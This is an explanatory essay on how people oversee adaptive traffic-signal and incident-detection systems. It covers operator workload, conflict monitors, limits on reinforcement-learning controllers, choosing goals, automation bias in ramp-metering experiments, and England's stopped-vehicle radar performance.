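If software made one adjustment per 90-second cycle at each of a city's 1,000 junctions, it would make 40 adjustments an hour at each junction and 40,000 across the city. Ten operators sharing these equally would get 4,000 each per hour. Working without a break, they would have 0.9 seconds for each adjustment.

That is too little time to find the junction on a map, let alone judge its timings. Even at 30 seconds per adjustment, the city would need about 333 operators on duty at all times. The example understates the workload, because local controllers make further decisions within each cycle, such as ending a green light early.

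Operators with a veto would still have only 0.9 seconds per adjustment if they had to check every one before it took effect. They can instead check a selection. If each check takes a minute, ten operators can check 600 adjustments an hour, or 1.5% of the total. The rest take effect unseen, so oversight depends heavily on how a person or program chooses which adjustments to check.

Operators would, however, have time to check diversions. Suppose the same city has 36 major incidents a day and an operator needs five minutes to check each diversion. The checks would take three hours in total, out of the 240 operator-hours available each day if ten posts are staffed around the clock. If the software redrew each plan ten times, as happened in Escondido, the checks would still take only 30 hours.

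Averages can mislead because crashes cluster in bad weather and rush hours. Six incidents within 15 minutes would take half an hour to check. Ten operators could share that work, but one operator alone on duty, as was often the case in Anaheim, could not keep up.

The position a person can hold therefore depends on how quickly the decision has to be made:

| Timescale | Typical decisions | Position a person can hold |
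|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Ending a green early, changing the next cycle's splits | Over the loop |
| Minutes | Starting a diversion, changing a sign, holding a bus | In the loop if somebody is free to decide, otherwise on the loop |
| Hours | Preparing signals for a football match, putting a faulty junction on a fixed plan | In the loop, often with time to ask a colleague |
| Months | Changing cycle limits, revising the library of diversions | In the loop for the change itself, and over the loop for everything the system then does within it |

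The first row applies to single adjustments. An operator can still be on the loop for a whole junction, by noticing that a queue has grown for ten minutes and switching the junction to a fixed plan. By then the software will have made six or seven adjustments, so the operator can correct the trend but is too late to stop the decision that started it.

Researchers have tested language models on decisions that take seconds, such as choosing the next signal phase, but mainly in simulation. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents that can handle text, images and other data, reports that established methods such as fixed-time and actuated control still run the signals. The evidence it reviews supports using the agents to interpret incidents, suggest strategies and configure controllers within limits.

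Besides speed, the likelihood and severity of harm matter. The PDPC recommends weighing these two factors when deciding how closely to involve people. A sign that wrongly warns of delays wastes a few minutes, while a diversion into a flooded underpass could kill someone. Although both decisions take minutes, the case for requiring approval is much stronger for the diversion. For the slower decisions, a city can also agree in advance on what would justify suspending a control policy and what would replace it. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) proposes this for adaptive signals and other systems.

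### One diversion in four steps

An operator can hold the right position, with a "reject" button, and still not know when to press it. Gaube and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a 2025 seminar in Germany, describe an overseer as someone who monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do and intervenes if necessary, then goes back to monitoring to see what changed.

Suppose a crash closes two lanes of a ring road at 4:40 p.m., and the software recommends sending drivers down a parallel avenue for an hour. An operator has to approve the plan.

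In the monitoring step, the operator compares the plan with the cameras, the police report and the list of roadworks. Gaube and colleagues set three conditions for this step: the information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. If a water company has dug up the avenue and told only the city's permit office, the operator cannot find out. If the roadworks are on the list but 40 lines down, the operator may miss them. If traffic on the avenue is moving at 25 km/h, the operator has to know whether that is normal for the time of day or the start of a jam.

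The operator finds that the roadworks have reduced the avenue to one lane near a fire station, so diverted traffic could block the fire engines. Without a diversion, thousands of drivers will queue on the ring road, where there may be further crashes. The operator has to assess and compare these risks without being sure how large either is.

**Decide.** Gaube and colleagues list several options that air traffic controllers have besides accepting or overriding a recommendation, such as modifying it, asking someone else to verify it, or switching off part of the system. Doing nothing can also be right if the plan is good, but here the diversion would not start without the operator's approval. The operator decides to modify the plan so that drivers join the avenue beyond the fire station.

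To **intervene**, the operator must have the authority and skill to make the change, and the change must be feasible. If the software offers only "accept" and "reject", the operator must reject the plan and set the signs and signals by hand, which could take longer than clearing the crash. If another agency owns the signals on the avenue, the operator also needs its cooperation. Once the new diversion is running, the operator checks the cameras again to make sure the fire station's exit is clear.

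The operator works in what Gaube and colleagues call the real-time layer of oversight. Gaube and colleagues also describe a systemic layer, where people look for patterns and change the system, and a compliance layer, where people enforce laws and contracts. A signal engineer might notice that operators altered the same diversion eight times out of ten, and arrange for the software to receive the permit office's records. A compliance officer might check whether the control room followed its own approval rules.

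Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people with formal oversight duties might each leave the job to the other. The same could happen when several agencies approve one traffic diversion. These exercises show that the framework helps to find gaps in an oversight plan, but the researchers did not measure whether using it reduces harm.

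People who review decisions afterwards may not learn whether their feedback has any effect. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with students and gave feedback on its answers. The lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference. The study was small and the task very different from traffic control, but an operator who reports the same faulty diversion every week and never hears back has little reason to keep reporting it.

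## Goals and limits set before the system runs

Nobody can check every decision an adaptive system makes, so people oversee it mainly by deciding in advance what it should try to achieve and what it must never do.

### Minimum times

The simplest limits are numbers that engineers enter into the controller. The *Traffic Control Systems Handbook*, an American reference work, lists minimum and maximum green times, as well as fixed lengths for the yellow, all-red and flashing "don't walk" intervals. Optimising software has to work within these limits.

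On a wide road, the time pedestrians need to cross often determines the shortest possible green. California's rules, in Caltrans' *Pedestrian Control Features* (2026), recommend a walk signal of at least 7 seconds, followed by enough time for someone who steps off the kerb as it ends to reach the other side at 3.5 feet per second. For a road 70 feet wide, the total is 7 + 70/3.5 = 27 seconds. Where older or disabled people often cross, engineers should consider a speed of 2.8 feet per second, which raises the total to 32 seconds. Where pedestrians do not need the full 7 seconds, the walk signal can be as short as 4. The rules also require a steady "don't walk" signal for at least 2 seconds before conflicting traffic starts.

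Even a safety limit therefore involves a choice about whom to plan for. In a 90-second cycle, the extra 5 seconds for slower walkers reduce the green time for other road users.

### The conflict monitor

These numbers don't protect anyone if the controller itself breaks down. American junctions therefore have a second device in the cabinet, called a conflict monitor or malfunction management unit. MARC (2023), the regional planning council for Kansas City, describes it as hardware that overrides the controller when it detects an unsafe condition.

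The controller sends a low-voltage signal to a switch, which turns the mains supply to a lamp on or off. The monitor measures the voltage on the lamp circuits, so it checks which lights are on rather than which ones the controller signalled to turn on. It can detect a switch stuck on green as well as a software bug.

The monitor compares the lit greens and yellows with a list of pairs that may run together. In North Carolina, the list is a circuit card for 18 channels, each for one set of lights, which makes 153 possible pairs. According to NCDOT's *2018 Conflict Monitor Programming*, the card comes with all its jumpers (small electrical links) in place, so every pair counts as a conflict until a technician removes the jumper between the two channels. Forgetting to remove a jumper causes a needless shutdown, but a technician who removes the wrong one leaves two streams of traffic unprotected.

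The monitor also checks the changeover between phases. In the device described in the *Model 2018 Operations Manual* (2020), a 2.7-second timer starts whenever a green ends. If a conflicting green or yellow comes on for at least a tenth of a second before the timer runs out, the monitor registers a fault. Monitors can also react to abnormal voltages, or when the controller stops sending the signal that shows it is working.

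After a fault, the monitor overrides the controller and the lights flash red in all directions, which drivers treat as a four-way stop. The State of Connecticut requires relays that keep the signals in normal operation while powered and switch them to flashing when power is lost. Some equipment turns the lights off instead, but Pennsylvania's transport department (PennDOT, 2013) tells municipalities to set faulty signals to flash rather than leave them dark. Under California's rules, pedestrian signals go blank while the others flash, so people on foot have no signal to follow.

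The junction's signals keep flashing until a technician arrives. Under the City of Toronto's *Conflict Flash Reset Procedure* (2012), the technician writes down the fault messages and the point the controller had reached, repairs the fault, records the repair, and only then resets the monitor. Resetting it first would get traffic moving sooner but could destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

None of this depends on the software that optimises the timings. The monitor has its own hardware, takes its own measurements and holds its own list of conflicts. A city can replace a fixed plan with a neural network and leave the card as it is, as long as the same movements are still allowed to run together. In Washington State, a technician tests the monitor without a controller by taking it out of the cabinet and connecting it to a machine that simulates conflicting signals (WSDOT, *Test Method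 T 423*, 2024). Pennsylvania allows temporary repairs to a broken controller, but not to a broken monitor.

However, the monitor catches only a few kinds of error. The *Knowledge Base* (2021) of Jefferson County, Colorado, notes that accidents or strong winds can turn a signal head to face the wrong traffic, so that drivers see the wrong light even though the voltages are correct. The 2.7-second test would also miss a changeover that was slightly too short. With 3 seconds of yellow and 1 of all-red, the next green normally starts after 4 seconds. If the controller skipped the all-red, the next green would start after 3 seconds and still pass. The monitor would also miss a side street that waited ten minutes for a green, because no forbidden pair would light up.

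### Limits on learned controllers

Software limits must cover some of what the monitor misses, especially for controllers that learn their own rules. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulation, and receives a numerical reward after each one. It gradually learns to choose the actions that bring the highest rewards. Nobody writes the program's rules, so engineers cannot check it by reading them, but they can restrict which actions it may choose.

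One way to limit a traffic signal program before it runs is to give it few decisions to make. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, the phases always come in the same order, and the program sets only the length of each green, which must be at least 15 seconds.

The program in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) has more freedom. It picks the next pair of compatible phases from eight options, but at any given moment some of them would break a rule, for instance by cutting short a minimum green. A technique called invalid action masking removes these. The program gives each option a score z, and its chance of choosing option i is

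P(i) = e^(z_i) / (sum of e^z over all options)

Three options with scores of 2, 1 and 3 would have chances of 24%, 9% and 67% of being chosen. If the third would break a rule, the mask replaces its score with a huge negative number. Its chance then falls to practically zero, even though it originally had the highest score, and the other two rise to 73% and 27%.

*Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a mask to make the program keep the current phase throughout the minimum green, the yellow and the all-red. In *A Hierarchical Signal Coordination and Control System* (2025), a coordination module decides which phases are available at each junction, and the learned program chooses from them. A mask can therefore enforce a plan for a whole road as well as protect a single junction.

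A program barred from using unsafe phases can still leave drivers on a quiet side street waiting too long. *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* (2025) adds limits on how long a light may stay green and how many times in a row a phase may be skipped, partly to even out waiting times between directions. Suppose these limits are 40 seconds and three skips, and each changeover takes 5 seconds. As the paper counts skips, at most four other greens can come between two greens for the same phase, so drivers waiting for that phase would wait at most about three minutes (4 × 40 + 5 × 5 = 185 seconds).

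Engineers can also cap how much signal timings can change in each cycle, much as SCATS shifts green time in small steps. With a cap of 4 seconds per 90-second cycle, moving 20 seconds of green from one road to another would take five cycles, or seven and a half minutes. The cap slows the response to a sudden jam, but it gives an operator time to notice if the timings are moving the wrong way.

A mask prevents the program from choosing a forbidden action. Some training methods only subtract points for the action, so the program may still break the limit if the rest of the reward is large enough. Cities still need the conflict monitor even with a mask, because the mask is also software and a programming error could disable it.

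### Choosing the goal

The software needs a goal to pursue within its limits. If that goal is to reduce delay, the result depends on whose delay the software counts. For example, a change in timings could save 600 vehicles an hour 5 seconds each but make 200 pedestrians an hour wait 20 seconds longer each.

| What the software counts | Seconds saved per hour | Seconds lost per hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
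| Vehicles only | 3,000 | 0 | Saves 3,000 |
| People, with 1.3 in each vehicle | 3,900 | 4,000 | Loses 100 |
| People, with one of the vehicles a bus carrying 40 | 4,094 | 4,000 | Saves 94 |

The change looks clearly good if only vehicles are counted, but slightly harmful if people are counted instead. One full bus is enough to reverse the result.

An operator watching for faults would see nothing wrong in any of these cases, because the detectors work, the signals stay within their limits, and traffic moves as the software predicted. A person could object only if they knew what the software takes into account.

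A total also does not show how the gains and losses are spread. Each pedestrian loses four times as much time as each driver gains. A city that did not want anyone to lose more than 10 seconds would reject the change, however many people were in the cars. The same problem arises when software adds up results across junctions. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025) trains the controllers of nine junctions on the sum of their rewards. If eight junctions each gain 2 points and the ninth loses 10, the total still rises by 6.

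San Diego's delay formula counted people, but only those in cars, trucks and buses. Sometimes the equipment determines who is counted before anyone discusses it. SCATS counts the vehicles that pass its detectors, but it usually registers pedestrians through a push button, which sends the same request whether one person is waiting or fifty.

At a crossing near the ferries in Manly, Sydney, the number of people can rise from a dozen to over a thousand within minutes. The state government added thermal cameras that detect the size of the crowd, and the SCATS signal system then gives pedestrians longer or more frequent green lights. The NSW Government's *Wait less, walk safer* reports a 34% drop in people stepping out on the flashing red signal, which suggests that pedestrian green time affects safety as well as delay.

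The University of Melbourne's *Smart corridor improves traffic flow for fairer roads* states that Melbourne's junctions currently prioritise cars. In the university's preliminary simulations of one busy road, moving 4% of the traffic elsewhere let the road carry 12% more people. A system designed only to move vehicles along that road would not be set up to look for such a solution.

### Systems that turn goals into timings

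In some systems, staff state the goal and software works out the signal timings. Simplifai Systems, which works with researchers at the University of Huddersfield, has built one that sits on top of SCOOT, the British adaptive system. As Traffic Technology Today described it in 2024, operators might ask for shorter journeys along a road, or for as many vehicles as possible to enter or leave it. The software simulates traffic under different signal strategies until it finds the most effective one, which goes to SCOOT as instructions.

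The team tried this in June 2023, when Muse played to about 33,000 people at Huddersfield's stadium. The concert added about 10,000 journeys to the rush hour. The team ran the simulations the day before and uploaded the settings they expected to need. On the night, their strategies controlled one road while the usual system ran another. Mauro Vallati, who leads the research, said that the number of queuing and delayed vehicles fell by 60%, based on a comparison with the other road and with past events such as a Green Day concert. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one evening, and the two roads may carry quite different traffic.

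The delay in SCOOT's sensor data made oversight easier. SCOOT took hours to release the data, so the software could not generate new timings during the concert. It could only switch between strategies that the team had already uploaded, which engineers had time to examine beforehand. Vallati would prefer to use live data and change the timings immediately, provided they have passed validation. That validation would have to be automatic, or cover a range of possible timings in advance.

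All the goals Vallati listed concerned vehicles, although a concert crowd includes many people on foot. At Manchester's AO Arena, the sensor company VivaCity helps balance the needs of pedestrians and vehicles when events end.

In Coventry, Maria Chli of Aston University and George Vogiatzis of Loughborough University use rewards to set goals for a controller they trained on camera pictures. They can reward it more for letting through an ambulance than a bus, and more for a bus than a car. Near a school, they could put pedestrians first when the school day starts and ends. But in their early research in London, the software had trouble telling buses from Royal Mail trucks of a similar size and colour, and gave both the priority meant for buses.

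### Testing before and after release

Controllers that learn by trial and error are usually trained in simulation first, because they could cause chaos on a real road while still learning. The Coventry team trained its controller for about three days on artificial images that look like CCTV footage, in varied weather and light. Chli wanted this variety because a controller may cope badly with real conditions that were missing from its training. A simulation also contains its makers' assumptions, so if it leaves out pedestrians, tests cannot show whether they wait too long.

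Engineers can then connect the software to live detectors but not to the signals, and record what it would have done. The record shows whether the software copes with missing data, how often it reaches its limits, and whether its choices look sensible to someone who knows the junction. Engineers still can't tell whether traffic would improve, because the software's decisions don't affect the queues it responds to. For example, if it would have cut 10 seconds of green time from a side street, the longer queue there never forms, and its next decision is based on the queue that the old timings produced.

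A staged rollout provides the first real evidence of how a controller performs. Coventry's went live at three junctions in November 2023. The researchers studied each junction separately before looking at them as a network, and Chli knew the system might just move a jam elsewhere.

The City of Moreton Bay, north of Brisbane, planned to start its pilot of AI-powered traffic signals at a single junction in the suburb of Petrie in late 2026. According to *Could AI control traffic lights*, by the Australian motoring organisation NRMA, researchers at the Queensland University of Technology have used AI to analyse busy junctions since 2024, and the project will run until 2029. The city's *Green light for Australia-first pilot of AI-powered traffic signalling* (2026) says a more complex junction will follow if the first succeeds, but does not define success. Testing at a quiet junction is a safe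 way to find faults, but it shows little about queues that spill from one junction into the next.

After release, engineers need to check that the goals and limits still suit the street. PennDOT recommends taking baseline measurements so that a municipality can tell whether its signals are performing better or worse over time. It also suggests questions for routine inspections, such as whether the timings suit the traffic and whether the junction accommodates pedestrians.

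A controller that keeps learning needs closer review. Vogiatzis said that the Coventry controller learns while in use, so after a few months it may behave differently from the version that passed the tests. Engineers would have to repeat the tests regularly or stop the learning between reviews.

### Whose priorities

The Petrie trial has also raised questions of fairness. Mirjalili (2026), in *AI-powered traffic lights trialled*, an article for The Conversation, describes a junction near a school at 8:30 a.m., where queuing cars, a bus full of children, a cyclist and some students who want to cross are all waiting. The software has to decide who goes first. Mirjalili, a professor of artificial intelligence at Torrens University Australia, argues that this choice also affects how people travel. If cars always get priority, more people may keep driving, whereas a city that favours buses, cyclists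 and pedestrians may gradually depend less on cars.

This is plausible for a city-wide system, although Mirjalili gives no estimate of the effect. One junction in Petrie is unlikely to change anyone's habits. Either way, councils should decide on their public goals before they turn to the technology, and explain those goals. They should also tell people what data the system collects, how they test it, and who is responsible if something goes wrong.

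The council's announcement is mostly about drivers. It begins by promising them less unnecessary waiting at red lights, then adds that the system can prioritise buses and cyclists. The mayor expects pedestrians to benefit too. New sensors will distinguish cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, so the council could count them all. The announcement does not explain how the council will weigh these groups' interests, and it mentions no consultation with residents.

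The council also plans to shorten the all-red period "while maintaining safe margins", so that drivers spend less time waiting at an empty junction. It does not specify the margins, which matter most to anyone still crossing when the lights change, such as a slow cyclist. A conflict monitor with only a 2.7-second test might not detect margins that were too small.

South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport's *Smart technology trial to save commuters time and money* (2026) also describes AI's benefits in terms of motorists' time. It puts the cost to the state's economy at more than $33,000 for every 5,000 motorists who wait 20 minutes in the morning peak, or about $20 for each hour a motorist waits. A business case that used only this figure would put no value on pedestrians' time.

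QUT's *Local governments are using AI without clear rules or policies* reports that the public knows very little about how councils use AI, and residents can hardly object to priorities they don't know about. Although few people could comment usefully on a reward formula, most could say how long a child should have to wait outside a school, or whether a full bus should go before ten cars. Engineers could turn those answers into limits and weights.

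## Noticing that the system is wrong

The limits engineers set in advance do not help much when a sensor fails and sends the software plausible but false numbers. Someone on duty has to notice the error, which even a competent, careful person may miss.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, an operator may approve a diversion without looking at the list of roadworks on the next screen. Complacency means that people stop watching a system closely because it usually works. After months of good incident detection, an operator may no longer check the camera feeds, and so miss a crash that the software failed to report. Unlike automation bias, complacency may involve no wrong output on the screen for the operator to question.

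Distrust is the opposite problem, and false alarms often cause it. An operator who has checked an empty lane on camera twenty times in one evening may put off checking the next alarm, even if a van has broken down there. A remedy for complacency can make distrust worse. A more sensitive detector misses fewer crashes, which matters if nobody is watching the cameras, but it usually raises more false alarms.

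A control room's records rarely show why an operator approved a bad plan. The operator may have accepted it unchecked, or may have checked it carefully and made a mistake they would have made without the software. To tell the difference, researchers need to know what people decide when they cannot see the software's advice.

### Data from the wrong ramp

For the doctoral thesis *Coping with Unreliable Automation* (University of Birmingham), Morar (2018) ran three experiments in which people checked a computer's advice on ramp metering. The tasks came from the Grenoble control room, where ramp meters followed fixed schedules. Operators could not change these schedules, so the task was new even to the professionals.

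In the first experiment, the screen had four panels: a graph of recent traffic on a ramp, a map, a diagram of 17 ramp meters, and the computer's suggestion to raise, lower or keep the rate at which the lights let cars through. The rule was to raise a low rate when many cars were waiting, lower a high rate when few were waiting, and otherwise keep the rate the same. Participants also had to check that all four panels referred to the same ramp, because slow processing could cause the computer to give a suggestion for a different one. They were supposed to accept a suggestion only if it followed the rule and the panels matched, as happened in 8 of the 32 trials.

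Three professionals scored 97%, 100% and 97%. Morar also tested 17 students and excluded one who had misunderstood the task. Three of the remaining 16 did as well as the professionals, but the other 13 scored below 95%, and the lowest score was 69%. These 13 were good at spotting suggestions that broke the rule, but when the suggestion fitted the graph and the panels showed different ramps, they gave the right answer in only one trial out of eight on average.

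Morar also tracked the eye movements of seven students. Both the weaker and the stronger students glanced at nearly all the panels, but the weaker ones spent a larger share of their time on the graph. Morar compares them to radiologists who stop searching an X-ray once they have found one abnormality. Some students may also have forgotten that they had to compare the ramp numbers. Either way, they rejected the computer's bad suggestions but took the data behind them for granted.

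An operator with the same habit would catch a plan that did not suit the traffic on the screen, but would miss one based on the wrong traffic data. The three professionals avoided this mistake, but they are too few to show that experience protects against it.

### Did people copy wrong advice?

Morar's second experiment varied how often the advice was right. Of the 23 students recruited, 19 attempted every condition and were included in the analysis. Each faced 128 decisions, half with advice that was right 25% of the time and half with advice that was right 81% of the time. In some trials they answered before seeing the advice, and in others afterwards. In half of the trials they also had to select a reason for their answer, and the computer gave a reason too. Nobody told them whether their answers were right.

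Mean accuracy was about 90% with the poor advice and 94% with the better advice, but the difference was not statistically significant. Answering before seeing the advice did not affect accuracy. Giving reasons raised the median decision time from about 6 seconds to 9.5 without making people more accurate. When the better advice appeared first, median accuracy was lower with reasons (93.75%) than without (100%), a difference of one answer in 16. Some participants told Morar that they had treated the form as a separate task.

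Morar concludes that people tended to accept advice that was usually right even when it was wrong, which would be automation bias, but the figures do not show this for the typical participant. The better advice was right in 13 of 16 trials, or 81.25%, and median agreement with it was also 81.25%. A participant who accepted all the good advice and rejected all the bad would have agreed 81.25% of the time, and one who accepted everything would have agreed 100% of the time. Accepting some bad advice and rejecting an equal amount of good advice would also produce 81.25% agreement, but it would have lowered accuracy, and median accuracy with the better advice was 100%.

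The order of answering is stronger evidence. People who answered before seeing the computer's advice could not have copied it, but they agreed with it about as often as people who saw it first.

Morar points out that a quarter of the results were above 85.11% agreement, which suggests that some people conformed. But the analysis left out unusually slow answers, about two in every 16, and this could also produce such scores even if nobody conformed. If one of those two trials had good advice and the other had bad advice, a participant who made no mistakes would have agreed with the computer in 12 of the remaining 14 trials, or 85.7%. Accuracy on the trials with bad advice would show whether people conformed, but Morar gives accuracy only for all trials combined.

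Participants could also choose whether their own answer or the computer's should count as final. They chose the computer's more often when it was usually right, and showed a weak tendency to choose it when the two answers were the same. Morar suggests that they may have wanted to pass on responsibility. In a control room, choosing between identical answers would not affect traffic.

### What an hour in a laboratory leaves out

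The third experiment compared two screen layouts with 24 people who had never worked in traffic management. The first layout spread the information over several windows, and the second put the ramp data on the main map and automatically showed the relevant camera picture. The second layout cut the median time per decision from 14.3 seconds to about 10, with no significant change in overall accuracy.

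However, accuracy with the combined layout depended on the quality of the advice. Median accuracy was 95% when the advice was right 80% of the time, and 85% when it was right only 20% of the time. Morar found no significant effect of advice quality with the separate windows, and suspects that the convenience of the combined layout encouraged people to go along with the computer. Each participant made only ten decisions in each condition, so the gap amounts to a single answer and is only weak evidence.

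In all three experiments, participants could easily expect errors, since even the best advice was wrong about one time in five. They could also work out the right answer from a simple rule. If a system were wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and an operator handled ten a day, the operator would see an error about once every 100 working days. A session of an hour or less cannot show whether the operator would still check properly after 99 days without an error, or at 4 a.m. while talking to a police officer on the phone.

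Faas and colleagues note that most research on people overseeing AI consists of short laboratory trials outside people's normal work. The tutors they followed for three months disliked how repetitive the checking was, which a one-hour trial would hardly reveal. A filter that let the tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating. The researchers did not measure how many errors the tutors missed, so it is unclear from this study whether boredom made them miss more.

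Research on traffic operators and automation goes back to the early 1990s, when the American government paid for a control-room simulator with three operator desks and computer-generated camera views of Atlanta. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Human Factors in Advanced Traffic Management Systems (ATMS)* (1996), operators confirmed more incidents with automatic detection than without it. They did best when the system was fast and missed few incidents. They also found incidents sooner with preset camera views than with views they chose themselves. The agency's summary gives no figures and does not mention false alarms, which became the main difficulty when England installed automatic detection on its motorways.

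### Stopped vehicles on England's motorways

England's smart motorways use electronic signs, cameras and sensors to manage traffic. Their figures cannot be applied directly to city streets, but their operators, like those in cities, have to decide which alarms to believe. On some stretches the hard shoulder is now a permanent traffic lane, so a driver who breaks down between emergency areas may have to stop in moving traffic. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs these roads, installed radar on those stretches to detect stopped vehicles.

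When the radar raises an alarm, the system automatically sets signs further back to "Report of obstruction". An operator then finds the place on camera, classifies the alarm, and if necessary closes the lane with a red X and sends a traffic officer. The warning sign is therefore automated actuation, while the lane closure is decision support. If the alarm is false, drivers see the warning before an operator can check the alarm.

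National Highways required the radar to detect at least 80% of stopped vehicles, within 20 seconds, with false alarms making up less than 15% of all alerts. The Office of Rail and Road's *First Annual Assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2022) reported tests on 17 stretches of motorway. The radar detected 67.5% of stopped vehicles, taking 47.6 seconds on average, and 74.8% of alerts were false. Results were worst in the Midlands, where the radar detected 59.6% of stopped vehicles and 83.5% of alerts were false.

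Some of the alerts classed as false came from vehicles that really had stopped, but in a queue or only for a moment, so they required no action. An operator still had to look at each one.

The regulator warned that false alerts created extra work, could reduce operators' and drivers' confidence, and could lead operators to miss real alerts. It did not measure lost confidence or missed alerts, but it reported how quickly operators responded. They were supposed to classify 95% of alerts within 90 seconds, but from April to August 2022 they managed less than 70%. National Highways partly blamed bursts of hundreds of alerts at a time. Operators in the West Midlands told the regulator that their new camera controls were slow to respond, which may also have contributed.

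### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose vehicles stop on a stretch of motorway 50 times a day and the radar detects 80% of these stops. It raises 40 true alarms and misses ten stops. If it also raises 200 false alarms, the control room receives 240 alarms a day, of which one in six is real.

If each alarm takes a minute to check, operators spend four hours a day on them, including three hours and 20 minutes on unimportant ones. Skipping half of the alarms at random would save two hours a day but leave about 20 real stops unchecked.

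The same radar could look excellent by another measure. If it made 100,000 checks of clear road a day, 200 false alarms would be an error rate of only 0.2%. Most of its alarms are false because real stops are far rarer than the opportunities for error. The frequency of the real event, called the base rate, affects how far an operator should believe an alarm, as these variations show.

| Situation | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
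|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 | 200 | 1 in 6 |
| Radar detects every stop | 50 | 200 | 1 in 5 |
| Only 10 real stops a day | 8 | 200 | 1 in 26 |
| False alarms cut to 7 | 40 | 7 | About 6 in 7 |

Perfect detection would make each alarm only slightly more likely to be correct. On a quieter road, alarms from the same equipment would be much less likely to be correct. To meet the requirement that fewer than 15% of alerts be false, the system in the original example could raise no more than seven false alarms a day.

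Detecting a breakdown would be even harder on city streets, where a detector would have to distinguish it from hundreds of ordinary stops for red lights, deliveries and parking.

### After the repairs

In the first half of 2023, National Highways updated the software to improve the radar and filter out repeated alerts from queues. The results improved dramatically:

| | Required | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
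|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicles detected | At least 80% | 67.5% | 89% | 86% | 85% |
| Alerts that were false | Under 15% | 74.8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Average time to detect | At most 20 s | 47.6 s | 12.2 s | 12.9 s | 16.2 s |
| Stretches tested | | 17 | 21 | 12 | 25 |

Part of the improvement may come from a change in the test, as Highways Magazine's *National Highways recalculates smart motorway tech performance* pointed out. Testers compare the alerts with 24 hours of recorded camera footage. From 2023 they left out every alert that the footage could not confirm or rule out, for instance because the camera was pointing the other way when the vehicle stopped. According to the Office of Rail and Road's *Second annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network*, this excluded 3,286 of 3,850 alerts (85%).

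There is still good reason to believe the repairs worked, though how much they improved performance is less certain. On three stretches, National Highways analysed data from before and after the update using both the old and the new method, and both showed an improvement. The regulator's staff also visited a control room and saw far fewer false alerts than on a similar visit the year before.

The excluded alerts also show why operators may find it hard to judge an alarm system. On the M20, more than half of the confirmed stops lasted less than 135 seconds. An operator who turns the camera a little late may see an empty lane after the driver has moved on, wrongly conclude that the alarm was false, and lose trust in the detector.

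The latest figures, from the Office of Rail and Road's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026), show that the radar detected 786 of 926 stopped vehicles in the 2025 tests. It detected 88% of those 786 within 20 seconds, so about three-quarters of all stops produced an alert that quickly. The radar did not detect the other 140 vehicles, and operators who relied on it alone would have missed them. Separate traffic sensors can help because they automatically lower the speed limit when traffic slows, and an operator who sees this can look for the cause.

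Some installations perform well below the national average. Highways Magazine reported that one in four installations missed core requirements in the 2023 tests, and that the worst detected only 66% of stopped vehicles. Ames (2025) reported in *SVD performance worsening, new data suggests* that a third of the systems tested in 2024 fell short of the minimum detection rate. In 2025, six of 25 stretches fell short of it. The regulator described all the misses that year as close, but its own results show an average detection time of 47.5 seconds on one stretch of the M1. That average covers only 13 detected vehicles, so a few very late alerts could explain it.

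The false-alarm figures are also less certain for individual stretches of road. Between junctions 16 and 19 of the M1, the radar raised 428 alerts in 24 hours, and the testers could not verify 337 of them. Of the other 91, 13% were false, which is within the limit. If a quarter of the unverified alerts were also false, the overall share would be about 22%, well above the limit.

### Helping people notice

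A display could help operators by showing when the data do not match. Morar suggests making people acknowledge that panels refer to different ramps, or putting related information together. The first experiment shows why this might help, but none of the three experiments tested such a warning. The combined layout in the third experiment saved time without improving accuracy, so rearranging a screen may not be enough. For a simple mismatch, such as two different ramp numbers, software could compare the numbers and withhold its advice until they agree. This would work only for mismatches that someone had anticipated.

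The evidence on confidence displays is mixed, partly because the term covers two kinds of information. One is the system's track record, such as how many of its recommendations proved right last month. Morar cites a 2009 study of a combat identification system, by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, in which information about reliability improved how people relied on the system. The other kind is a confidence score for the current recommendation. Morar doubts that this helps, because software working from corrupt data may assign a high score to a recommendation that is completely wrong. In San Diego, for instance, operators could not tell from a displayed score that a data service had discarded the traffic counts behind it.

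Morar would rather show people the data or reasons behind a recommendation. This seems sensible, but the second experiment offers little support for it. The computer gave its reasons only in trials where participants also had to give theirs, so the results cannot show whether seeing the computer's reasons would have helped on its own.

Changing when an alert sounds has the best evidence from daily operation. England's system suppresses alerts when traffic slows to 40 mph or less, because cars in a queue constantly stop and start. After the 2023 update made this filter work properly, the regulator directly observed the drop in false alerts. A vehicle that breaks down in slow traffic may not trigger an alert, although National Highways considers the risk of a collision low at those speeds. A city could not copy this rule, because it would suppress alerts on most streets nearly all day.

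Alarm thresholds involve a similar trade-off. National Highways estimated that radar performing as required, with 80% detection, would cut the risk from a vehicle stopped in a traffic lane by 51.8%, and that 85% detection would cut it by 53.1%. If the extra detection came from a more sensitive threshold, the added false alarms could easily outweigh the benefit. These estimates come from a risk model, though, and the regulator has asked the company to repeat them with recent operating data.

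Alarms and advice do not become useless at any one level of reliability. Morar cites a review by Wickens and Dixon, which found that automation less than 70% reliable was often worse than none, especially when operators were busy. The students in Morar's own study were no less accurate when they saw the poor advice before answering. However, they had only one simple decision to make at a time, and a control room at rush hour is closer to the conditions Wickens and Dixon warned about.

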